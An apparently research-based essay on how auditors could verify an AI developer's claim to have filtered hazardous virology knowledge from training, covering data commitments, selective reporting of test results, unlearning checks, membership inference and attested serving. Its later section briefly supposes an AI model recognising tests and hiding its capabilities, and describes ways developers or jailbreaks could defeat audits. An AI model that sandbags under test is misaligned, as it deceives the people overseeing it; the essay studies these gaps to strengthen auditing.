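A developer can commit to an incomplete list. If the developer leaves out ten million documents before computing the root, every later proof of membership will still succeed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

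### Testing whether the listed data produced the model

To test whether the list is complete, the auditor has to connect it to the model's weights. The list is complete for that model if every update from a random starting point to the final checkpoint used only listed documents. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, describes a case this check has to catch, in which a developer trains on a private dataset first and on the declared one afterwards.

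Forgery is one obstacle. *SciCheck* (2026) reports that researchers showed forged training logs could pass proof-of-learning, an early version of the retraining test, and cost less to produce than honest training.

Choi and colleagues made such forgeries harder in 2023. Besides their memorisation and retraining tests, they proposed that the developer compute a seed from the hashes of all the documents. The seed fixes both the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single document changes the seed, which gives unrelated starting weights and an unrelated data order. This makes it very difficult to train on one dataset and afterwards invent another that appears to lead to the same model. The new tests use as little as 1.3% of the computing power of the original training, not counting any retraining.

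The tests detected transcripts that joined two separate runs, checkpoints that came from averaging instead of training, and declared data that the developer had skipped. Added data was harder to detect. Choi and colleagues divided a training run into 18 segments and added undeclared computer code to one of them, equal to 5% of that segment's data. The memorisation test did not detect the code, but the weights changed by a suspicious amount in that segment, and retraining it confirmed the addition. Each segment contained about 490 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so the added code came to about 25 million tokens, as much as 2,500 scientific papers of 10,000 tokens each.

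A developer could hide undeclared data by dropping some declared data from the same segment, so that the total change in the weights looks normal. Retraining would still reveal the addition, but only if the auditor retrained that segment. The sampling formula for documents also applies to segments. If a run has 1,000 segments, five of them contain undeclared data and the auditor retrains ten at random, the chance of catching the addition is about 5%. Because of hardware noise, no two runs end with identical weights, so the auditor has to tolerate some difference, and a very small addition might fall within it.

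Later work has mostly made the checks faster and more frequent. In *PoTS* (2025), an auditor checks individual steps during training, and each check takes a third as long as a training step. The checks look for hidden triggers planted in up to 10% of the data, a far larger share than a few thousand virology papers in a billion documents. *ReplayAudit* (2026) shows that an exact rerun requires the optimiser's running averages, the random number generator's state and the position in the data, as well as the weights. If the two checkpoints in the invented example contain only weights, the auditor cannot faithfully repeat even the one stretch of training between them. *ReplayAudit* also covers an easier case, in which a client supplies the dataset and checks a hired provider, so the client already knows the complete list.

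Liu and Sharma's sealed recording program is the largest advance in detecting undeclared additions. In their comparison, it reliably detected added data where the memorisation test did not. They also tried to alter a finished 100-million-parameter model without disturbing its recorded fingerprint, but could not make a meaningful change undetected.

In those tests, though, Liu and Sharma spread the added data evenly over the run, so it affected many updates. If a developer confined the data to ten updates, replaying 1% of updates, as Liu and Sharma did, would miss it about nine times in ten, according to the sampling formula. The data would have to affect about 300 updates for a 95% chance of detection. With updates as large as those in Choi and colleagues' experiment, ten updates could hold about 500 scientific papers. A higher replay rate would make detection more likely but slow training.

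Mathematical proofs could in principle replace sampling. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone performed a computation correctly without revealing the private data used in it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that every update used the committed data from proofs about some property of the training or the finished model. A proof of the first kind would establish whether the list is complete for a given run, but such proofs are still impractical for large language models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes per training step for an older image-recognition network.

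Liang and colleagues prove only the score of a committed checkpoint on text that the auditor chooses afterwards. For the operations they measured, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. An auditor could use this to test a model without seeing its weights, but would learn nothing about which documents it was trained on.

All these methods check a training run the developer has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats the search for undeclared large-scale computing as a separate task, which depends on records of computing power.

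### How much missed text restores a capability

Before choosing a sample size, a financial auditor sets a tolerable misstatement, the largest acceptable error. The equivalent for a removal claim is the largest number of missed documents a model can train on without gaining the capability. No published experiment appears to have measured that number, so an auditor who has shown that fewer than 10,000 documents were missed does not know whether that is few enough.

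The closest evidence is in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered out medical text as a harmless stand-in for hazardous material. When they filtered individual tokens, their largest models used about 7,000 times the computing power that an unfiltered model would need to do equally well on medical text. When they filtered whole documents, the ratio was about 30. In a separate experiment with models of up to 521 million parameters, they flipped some of the token classifier's labels at random. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels 11% of the time, and a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. At high error rates, further errors made less difference.

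Rathi and Radford also found that a poor classifier can still make a good filter if the developer sets the cut-off low enough to remove almost everything suspicious. The model then loses knowledge of other subjects, and only larger models can make up for part of that loss.

Random filtering errors are probably less harmful than real ones, because a real filter may miss every paper in one language or on one subtopic and so leave a complete body of knowledge in place. Glarou and Jaggi list missed subdomains among the questions their filtering experiments leave open.

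Model size adds to the uncertainty. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through. They cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that picked up basic French from stray phrases in some of its English training documents. An auditor who classified each document by its main language would have found no French in that corpus.

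A model may also produce unwanted output even if the filter missed no documents. The image generators in *No Safe Dose* were trained on pictures that had passed a safety filter, yet 16.6% of their output was unsafe. A stricter filter, which discarded another 14.7% of the pictures, reduced the unsafe share only to 13.6%. This result may not carry over well to virology, because an image generator can probably assemble an unsafe picture from ordinary parts more easily than a language model can work out a laboratory protocol from general biology.

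EleutherAI's results are more reassuring. Its filtered models largely withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens. If each of the 10,000 missed documents in the example had 1,000 tokens, they would total 10 million, a thirtieth of that amount. The comparison is loose, because a model may learn differently from text scattered through pretraining than from text concentrated in fine-tuning, and a much larger model may need less text to learn the same material.

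## Choosing which results and checkpoints to show

In the invented example, the developer chose the two checkpoints and the test results in the folder. Those choices can mislead the auditor even if every result is genuine.

### What picking the lowest score does

Test scores vary even when the model stays the same. A language model's output is usually partly random, so it may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Changing the questions or the wording of the prompt adds more variation. If a model gets about a third of questions right, its scores on tests of 250 freshly drawn questions will have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 3 percentage points.

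Suppose the developer runs such a test ten times on a model whose average score is 33%, and reports only the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or 4.6 points, below the mean. The developer would report about 28%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and this would be an accurate record of a real run. The average gap would be 1.7 points with two runs and 5.6 points with 20. A team that reruns a test whenever the hazard score looks too high, and stops when it looks reasonable, will introduce a similar bias even if it doesn't intend to.

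Larger tests reduce the problem. If the 0.4-point uncertainty in Chen and colleagues' accuracy figures is a standard deviation, the lowest of ten runs would be 0.6 points below the mean, much less than the 2.9-point effect of their filter.

The scoring rule can matter more than the choice of run. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research skills, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow the model several attempts at each task. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time, so a developer could accurately report either 10% or 65%. Which figure is more relevant depends on whether a user could recognise the successful attempt, which is easier with code that either runs or crashes than with a laboratory protocol.

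An auditor who can test the same model again avoids much of this, because the new scores will average 33% however many runs the developer discarded. Selection does more damage when the auditor cannot repeat the work, for example because it was a long trial with human volunteers or because the developer has deleted the checkpoint. Retesting also doesn't help if the developer showed a checkpoint that really is weaker than the others, because the new scores will be low too. The auditor then has to find out whether the developer released that checkpoint.

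### When silence is informative

A sceptical reader could try to counter selective reporting by treating every missing result as bad news. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows when this works. In the model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport it. If communication is free and the buyer can detect withholding, the buyer assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) independently derives the same result.

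Suppose many developers each know their own model's hazard score, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer can publish its score or stay silent. If readers assumed that silent developers averaged 50, every developer below 50 would gain by publishing. The developers still silent would then average 75, so those below 75 would publish too. This would continue until only the developer with the highest score had nothing to gain from publishing.

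The result depends on several premises, some of which hold better than others for a removal claim. Reports must be truthful, which an auditor can partly ensure by tracing results to the model's original output. Disclosure must also do no harm, which is doubtful for biological hazards because detailed results could help a weapon maker, though a confidential audit reduces that risk. Finally, readers must be sceptical when results are missing. An auditor can adopt this as a rule, but a member of the public may not notice that a test is missing.

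The premise that readers know the developer has a result fits this case worst. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers withhold information whose release would not affect future earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether a manager has any information to release, so they can't distinguish a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

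Suppose that 20 of every 100 developers have a hazardous model, and that each developer has a 60% chance of having run a decisive test, whether or not its model is hazardous. Developers publish the result only if it shows that their model is safe. On average, 48 of the 80 developers with safe models have run the test and publish. The 52 silent developers are the 32 with safe models and no test, the eight with hazardous models and no test, and the 12 that know their model is hazardous. The probability that a silent developer's model is hazardous is therefore 20/52, or about 38%, up from 20% before readers knew whether it had published. If readers also knew that the developer had run the test, they could be certain that its model was hazardous.

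| Chance that the developer ran the test | Probability of hazard if the developer is silent |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22% |
| 60% | 38% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 100% | 100% |

Even a 10% chance that the developer never ran the test makes its silence considerably less suspicious. An auditor who can establish whether the developer ran the test removes this ambiguity. If the developer did not run it, the probability of hazard returns to 20%.

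The developer in the invented example supplied a folder. Suppose it contains one clean result from a test that misses a hazardous capability 30% of the time and never reports one that is absent. If the developer ran the test once, the clean result lowers the probability of hazard from 20% to 7%. But suppose the developer ran the test ten times and would have shown the auditor any clean result it got. If the misses are independent, even a hazardous model has a 97% chance of producing at least one clean result, so the probability of hazard only falls to 19.5%. The auditor receives the same page in both cases, so they need to know how many times the developer ran the test to interpret it.

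### Antidepressants, chatbots and failing drug batches

Selection is hard to measure because outsiders rarely have a complete list of results to compare with the published ones. Antidepressants are an exception. A company seeking US approval for a new drug must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including unpublished ones. In 2008, Erick Turner's group compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published.

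The review *Reporting bias in medical research* reports that the FDA considered 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. The FDA considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 remained unpublished, while journals published 11 with a positive conclusion and three without one. As a result, 94% of the trials in the journals appeared positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's assessment. The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files.

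The published results gave little sign of this. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* examined the same trials with funnel plots, graphs that often look lopsided when small unfavourable trials are missing. None of the 12 drugs had a lopsided plot. An auditor should therefore not expect a folder of selected results to look suspicious.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones. Most of the unpublished trials were of one drug, vilazodone. The FDA's files contained two positive and five negative trials of it, and journals had published only the positive ones.

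AI companies have had a similar opportunity on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. To see how much a company could gain this way, they entered two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

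The experiment was small, and Singh and colleagues never saw Meta's private scores, so they could not determine how much Meta gained. Their simulation is hard to use because they report its result both as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and as about 50 points from 20. Most of them also worked at Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticise. Still, the identical copies' scores could differ only by chance, and a company that published the better score would have moved up the ranking without improving its model.

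Drug factories can select results by retesting. When a sample failed a chemical test and the company Barr Laboratories could not find the reason, two more analysts retested it. Barr released the batch if both retests passed and the average of all three results was within limits. With a lower limit of 90, results of 89, 91 and 91 would pass. Judge Alfred Wolin (1993) rejected this rule in *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc*, a case that the US government brought on the FDA's behalf. He allowed some retesting but required companies to decide in advance when it would stop, and to reject the batch if the results were still unsatisfactory at that point.

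Wolin also ruled that when Barr used past batches to show that its manufacturing was reliable, it could exclude a failing result only if an investigation had traced it to an error by an analyst or operator. A successful retest was not enough. Barr also had to explain every gap in the chronological series of batches. Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs Out-of-Spec Test Results for All Reintroduced Products Must Be Reported* describes a later court order requiring Barr to tell the FDA about every result outside the limits for the products it brought back to market.

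### Making selection visible

A developer could register each test with the auditor before running it, specifying the checkpoint, the questions, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the score that would count against the removal claim. The auditor would then know that a result was due and could treat a missing result as a sign of an unfavorable one, as in Milgrom's model.

Registration also makes it harder to change the scoring rule afterwards. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* followed 105 antidepressant trials, including the 74 from 2008. Journal articles presented ten negative trials as positive by omitting unfavourable outcomes or swapping the main outcome with a secondary one. Readers could not have discovered this without the FDA's reviews.

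The evidence that registration makes reporting more accurate is encouraging but not conclusive. Requirements to register clinical trials began in 2005, and a 2007 US law required companies to report the results. Turner and colleagues found that accurate reporting of negative trials rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones. But the newer trials were also about three times as large, and only 15 of them were negative, so registration may not explain the whole improvement. Turner and colleagues list no public registry number for the five unpublished vilazodone trials, which they found because the FDA had them on file.

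No regulator holds a comparable file for AI tests, and the tests are easier to hide. A drug trial can involve hundreds of patients, whereas a developer can run a multiple-choice test on its own machines without telling anyone. It could try several tests privately and register only those it expects the model to pass. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own measures instead of checking only those the company selected.

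A numbered log of all runs would cover the tests that nobody registered. The testing software would number each run in order and record its time, checkpoint, test version, settings and score. If the developer sent the auditor a hash of each entry as it was made, nobody could later delete a run and renumber the rest without being caught. In the example with ten runs, the log would show about seven runs that found the hazardous capability, as well as the clean run in the folder.

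Drug laboratories have long had a similar problem with paper records. FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Pharmaceutical Quality Control Laboratories* (1993) tells inspectors to expect raw data in bound books or on prenumbered sheets, and to look for an audit trail of changes to computer records. Inspectors had found measurements written on desk calendars, and laboratories that recorded results on loose sheets and copied only the good ones into the official worksheets.

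A log covers only the runs that go through the logging software, and an employee could copy the weights to another machine and test them there. The auditor would still have to trust the developer that nobody did this, but that is a narrower claim than "the folder contains every relevant test". It is also harder to violate, because someone would have to bypass the logging system rather than just leave a page out of a folder. A developer that has to log every result may decide to run fewer tests, so the auditor should also set a minimum set of tests to run.

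For Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing every score and limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. A limit reduces the bias but does not remove it. With the 3-point standard deviation used earlier, the lowest of three scores is on average 2.5 points below the mean, compared with 4.6 for the lowest of ten.

The auditor should also choose the checkpoints. The developer would supply a list of all saved checkpoints with their hashes, and the auditor would pick the one intended for release and several others. Checkpoints from before and after each later training stage are especially useful because they can show whether that stage brought the capability back. If the developer chose the pair, it could pick a stage that did not bring the capability back and avoid one that did. As with documents, the auditor can choose only from the list,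 and the developer may have left off a model it abandoned.

Singh and colleagues note that developers often finish with several candidate checkpoints that are good at different tasks, and releasing the least hazardous one is sensible. But the hazard score used to choose it will on average be too low, because a candidate that scored low by chance is more likely to be chosen. The auditor should retest the chosen candidate with new questions.

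Finally, a developer can choose whether to report results from before or after it adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. A model with safeguards may do badly on a hazard test because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to share it, and only a lack of knowledge supports a claim that the knowledge was removed. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report both sets of results. In its example, two models that are now old, GPT-4o and o1, both answered 70–75% of a set of weapons-related chemistry questions correctly. When FAR.AI turned the questions into openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A reader who saw only the compliance rates might have thought that o1 knew much less chemistry than GPT-4o.

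FAR.AI had no access to the models without their safeguards, so it relied on questions mild enough to avoid refusals. An auditor of a removal claim should ask for the version without safeguards. This is realistic, since OpenAI gave SecureBio a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without its biological safeguards.

### When the discarded runs were faulty

A developer may object that most of the runs it discards are faulty because jobs crash, prompts have the wrong format, or scoring programs fail to read correct answers. This is probably true, and a log full of such runs would take time to review and could make a careful developer look careless. An article in the trade magazine BioPharm International makes a similar complaint about the Barr case, arguing that the ruling and the FDA's response turned a minor quality-control problem into a major one. But it also says that the most significant abuse of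 statistics in the field is testing a batch repeatedly until it passes.

A company can keep every result without treating every bad one as decisive. Wolin called it extreme to reject a batch because one tablet in a million failed, and accepted that a laboratory cannot always find the cause of an error. The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) lets a company set a result aside if it documents an event that can reasonably explain the result, but the company must keep the original data. If it finds no such event, it must report all the results, though the batch may still pass. In one example, the first result is 89.5 against a lower limit of 90, and seven retests all give about 99. After a full investigation, the company might reasonably release the batch.

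Tests of hazardous capabilities need a stricter rule. In the FDA's example, all eight results measure the same quantity in the same material, so the odd one is probably a mistake. But if a model produces a working protocol in one attempt out of eight, the seven failures do not show that the success was a mistake. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, reasoning that developers could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher without difficulty.

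An auditor can also judge the objection by checking which way the errors push the scores. Crashes, missing tools and unreadable answers usually make a model look less capable, so a developer that discards only faulty runs should discard mostly low scores, making its model look more hazardous. If the discarded runs have higher hazard scores than the ones it kept, the auditor should closely examine the reasons for discarding them. Frequent faults are also a warning. The FDA expects laboratory errors to be relatively rare and treats frequent ones as a sign of poor training, badly maintained equipment or careless work.

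Even honest staff may look harder for faults in a run when its result is unwelcome. To avoid this, the developer can have someone check every run for faults before seeing its score. The auditor can then review a random sample of the discarded runs. If 10% of them had no real fault, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one such run. The auditor in the invented example cannot do this, because the folder contains no discarded runs and no record of how many there were.

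## Testing the model itself

The auditor in the invented example could put the folder aside and test the two checkpoints directly. Someone who favours this approach might argue that the auditor only needs to know whether the model can help a person make a viral weapon. Testing the model can establish that, so on this view it doesn't matter that the auditor cannot check the filter's history.

The first premise is largely right. Two models with identical weights have the same capabilities and respond the same way to fine-tuning, even if only one of the developers filtered its corpus. The second premise is weaker because testing can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot rule it out, however many attempts fail. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports that researchers have recovered knowledge after unlearning by training the model on hazardous text, training it on unrelated tasks, rephrasing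 the question, and using jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). An auditor who tried only one of these methods might miss knowledge that another would recover.

The filter's history therefore still matters because it is evidence about what the tests may have missed. In an earlier example, a clean result from a test that misses a hazardous capability 30% of the time lowered the probability of hazard from 20% to 7%. If verified records had already lowered the probability to 2% before the test, the same clean result would lower it to 0.6%.

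### What Deep Ignorance measured

*Deep Ignorance*, the filtering experiment led by Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI and Stephen Casper of AISI, shows how much direct tests can establish in favourable conditions. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on the unfiltered data. The "strong filter" removed every document that the word blocklist caught, while the "weak filter" used the classifier to restore some of them in the final phase.

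The biology questions came from WMDP, the public test of weapons-related knowledge. Three other models could answer 405 of the 1,273 questions from the answer choices alone, so the team dropped those and kept 868. They also ran a "cloze" version of 1,076 questions, in which they calculated which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability, without ever showing it the choices together. Guessing would score 25% on every test in the table.

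| Model | WMDP, multiple choice | WMDP, cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models appeared to know nothing about the subject when tested with cloze questions, but they kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance on multiple-choice questions. An auditor who used only one of these tests would therefore reach a different conclusion depending on which it was. The team suspects that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests, which would explain part of the gap.

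A low score could also mean that a model is unfamiliar with the multiple-choice format. To check this, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents from another source. Both gained only about two points on the WMDP questions, and the weakly filtered model remained well behind.

The team then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models largely withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 24,453 biology papers, including papers that the WMDP questions came from.

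A milder attack may be more useful to an auditor. The team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which teaches little or no hazardous virology, so any hazardous knowledge that appears afterward was probably already in the weights. The filtered models did not improve on the WMDP questions. But the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text without changing the training data. An auditor could use this test to catch a developer that suppressed a capability but claimed to have filtered the training data.

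Passing that test is weaker evidence that the developer did filter. Glarou and Jaggi made knowledge still harder to restore by adding suppression during pretraining, so a model's resistance to fine-tuning does not show which method produced it. *Deep Ignorance* also describes its attacks as a lower bound on the worst case and says that other attacks would probably extract more.

The models were small, were not trained as assistants, and scored only about 50% on the full WMDP test even without filtering. Leading models in 2026 have far more knowledge and can reason from it. However, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that filtering out medical text was more effective for larger models.

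### When the user supplies the hazardous text

A model can use information it never learned if the information is in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, asking each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using it, but no model withstood a combination of fine-tuning and hazardous text in the prompt.

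The developer in the invented example claims that its model "cannot help anyone make a viral weapon". Filtering can support only the narrower claim that the model does not know how to make one. EleutherAI points out that a person who can find a hazardous paper can also read it without a model, so the extra help may be small. That is less reassuring for a strong model, which might explain the paper, combine it with others or work out why an experiment failed. The auditor should test the model with relevant papers in the prompt and with a search tool, and the developer should limit its claim to what the tests covered.

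### What outsiders can repeat

Because the *Deep Ignorance* weights are public, outsiders can repeat the fine-tuning attack as well as the question tests. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, so a university group could repeat it, although it would have to apply for access to the hazardous papers. Repeating the pretraining of one model would take about five days on 128 chips. The team withheld the documents it removed, but an outsider could run the published filter on the public corpus and recover many of them.

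Outsiders can do much less with a closed model. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send questions and read answers, so they could run only the question tests out of those described above.

Even with the *Deep Ignorance* models, running the released files cannot prove that the "filtered" ones never saw the removed documents.

### Why weights cannot prove what a model forgot

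*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that different data can lead to the same weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, and each step averages the effects of a small batch of examples. Two different batches can have almost the same average. A developer could therefore edit its training log, replacing every batch that contained an unwanted document with one that lacks it but produces nearly the same step. The edited log would still lead to the same weights. Thudi and colleagues did this with standard models and datasets. They conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make about unlearning is that it ran a particular procedure designed for outside inspection.

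They were concerned with privacy, where a person wants to know whether a company has removed their data. With a hazardous capability, by contrast, the model is equally dangerous whichever log is true, if both logs lead to identical weights. But the developer offers the log as a reason to believe that the tests missed nothing, and a forged log gives no such reason.

Inspecting the procedure does not fully solve the problem either. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer that retrains its model without the unwanted data, but replaces each unwanted example in a batch with a permitted one that has a similar effect, such as its nearest neighbour in the same category. Every recorded step is genuine, so an auditor who repeats the steps finds nothing wrong, yet the model keeps information from the unwanted data.

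The trick also defeats a check in which the data's owner plants mislabelled examples, asks the developer to remove them, and then looks for their effect. Zhang and colleagues studied only unlearning by full retraining. Their method would probably preserve knowledge of a broad subject better than knowledge of a particular laboratory protocol, because a harmless paper is unlikely to contain the same steps and quantities.

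Checks that rely on a model's answers are easier to fool. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) faked unlearning in image classifiers. To "forget" a whole category, they retrained only the final layer, which made the model's answers confused but left its earlier layers unchanged. To "forget" individual images, they left the model unchanged, intercepted queries about those images and returned the model's predictions for other images of the same kind. Checks based on outputs accepted the fakes about 97% of the time.

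Zhou and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity before and after the supposed unlearning, using both images the model was meant to forget and similar ones it was meant to remember. This method rejected over 99% of the fakes and was right about 95% to 99% of the time in tests of unlearning methods. It requires a copy of the original model and assumes that the internal readings come from the model under test. The auditor in the example could use it only if one of the two checkpoints was saved before an unlearning step.

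A developer that knows the auditor's method could also prepare for it. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of these checks, assumes that a dishonest developer can alter its logs and fine-tune the final model to pass. Auditors therefore have a reason to keep some tests secret until they have the weights.

### Looking for a particular text

An auditor could also take a dangerous paper and try to determine whether the model was trained on it. This is called membership inference, and it often involves measuring how well the model predicts the text. The strongest versions compare the result with those from reference models, some trained on the text and some not.

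Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models to measure how well a test can tell whether a text was in a model's training data. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass over the data, the AUC stayed below 0.7. For the largest, with about a billion parameters, it was 0.553. Repetition made detection easier, with the AUC rising from 0.620 to 0.744 when a small model was trained with two passes over half the data.

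Leading models train on far more data, which may weaken the test further. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that a simpler membership test stops working for the average text once the dataset is large enough relative to the model.

Testing many papers together would help. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 suspect papers and 1,000 comparable ones that the model was certainly not trained on, and that the scores are independent and normally distributed. If the model had been trained on all the suspect papers, an AUC of 0.553 would mean that the two groups' average scores differed by about four standard errors, which is easy to detect. If it had been trained on only a tenth of them, the difference would be about 0.4 standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance.

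Finding comparable papers is also difficult. Some earlier studies reported high success rates because they used newer texts as the comparison group. Hayes and colleagues explain that such tests may detect when a text was written rather than whether the model was trained on it.

Whether an exact text was in the training data may be the wrong question for a removal claim. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a paraphrased training text can keep sensitive information without matching the original. A test could correctly show that a dangerous paper was absent from the corpus even though the model had learned the same protocol from a summary.

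### Volkswagen's emissions software

A test of the right model can still mislead if the model behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the standards in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

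CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that American law requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet the standards. Volkswagen's laboratory measurements were accurate, and its cars on the road carried the same software as the cars in the laboratory, so an inspector who confirmed that they were identical would have missed the problem. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the regulators uncovered the software after independent analysis. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then told manufacturers it would add tests designed to find such software and would no longer rely exclusively on laboratory tests.

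If an AI model recognised a test and hid what it could do, confirming that the released weights match the tested weights would offer no protection, because both copies would behave the same way. The auditor would need to run tests that look like ordinary use and try to bring out the hidden capability by fine-tuning the model.

A developer that serves a closed model can also choose which model answers each question. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe a provider that compares incoming questions with known test questions, then sends the matches to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. A developer could send an auditor's virology questions to a filtered model in the same way, while customers use an unfiltered one.

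### Detecting substituted answers

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, tested how much access an auditor needs to detect false answers. They trained 1,500 small classifiers to sort sets of five numbers into two categories. In half of the test cases, a simulated dishonest developer was asked about one input but returned the model's response to a nearby input that the model placed in the opposite category with similar confidence. The researchers trained detectors on about 1,050 of the classifiers and tested the detectors on others.

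Detectors that saw only the final answers did no better than chance (an AUC of about 0.50), regardless of their size or the number of questions. Access to the raw score behind each answer raised the average AUC by 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Even with all of this access, the average was only about 0.69. When detectors had more than the final answers, adding questions helped up to about 100 per model.

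The chance-level result probably does not carry over directly to large language models. Each classifier chose between two categories, whereas a paragraph of text contains much more information about the model and the question that produced it. However, the detectors learned from about a thousand similar models for which the researchers knew the correct answer, and no auditor has that many leading models to learn from.

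Goyal and colleagues used large models in another experiment, which concerned lies instead of substituted answers. They trained detectors on four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With 3,000 examples, the average AUC was 0.90 when the detectors had no access to hidden layers and 0.98 when they also had access to the layer nearest the output. Access to deeper layers added little on average, unlike in the classifier experiment. On kinds of lie the detectors had not been trained on, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access.

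An auditor who runs the weights on their own machine doesn't need a detector for substituted answers, because the answers come from that machine. A developer that runs the model itself and sends the auditor internal readings could falsify those too, although Goyal and colleagues consider readings from many layers harder to fake than a single answer.

### Matching the tested model to the public service

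The auditor can record a hash of the tested weights. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can check that the hashes match. But even a harmless change alters the hash, and many services compress a model's weights to save memory, so the auditor should also test the compressed version and record its hash.

With a closed model, outsiders cannot hash the weights the service is using. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes that the developer run open-source server software in a protected part of the hardware. The hardware verifies which software is running, and the software reports the hash of the weights it has loaded. A customer can then compare that hash with the one on the auditor's certificate. In a test by Cai and colleagues on a model with 8 billion parameters, protected hardware reduced output by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one. Customers would still have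 to trust the hardware manufacturer.

The auditor should record the model's hash before showing the developer the hazard questions. In the certification process that *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes, the developer sees the audit data before committing to a model. If a removal claim were audited this way, the developer could train a model to fail those specific questions.

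A matching hash verifies only the weights. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out that the service can also change a model's behaviour while it runs, for example by adjusting its internal activity or filtering its output, and proposes that the hardware attest to these settings separately. If the model was trained on filtered data, its search tools should be checked too, because a tool that puts virology papers into the prompt could restore part of what the filter removed without changing the hash.

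Surprise checks can make it harder for a developer to treat auditors differently from other users. Under *IMMACULATE* (2026), the developer publishes a hash of its model and sends each user a commitment to the calculations behind the answer. The auditor poses as an ordinary user and asks for proof that the calculations came from the model with that hash only after receiving the answer, so the developer has to commit before it knows who is asking.

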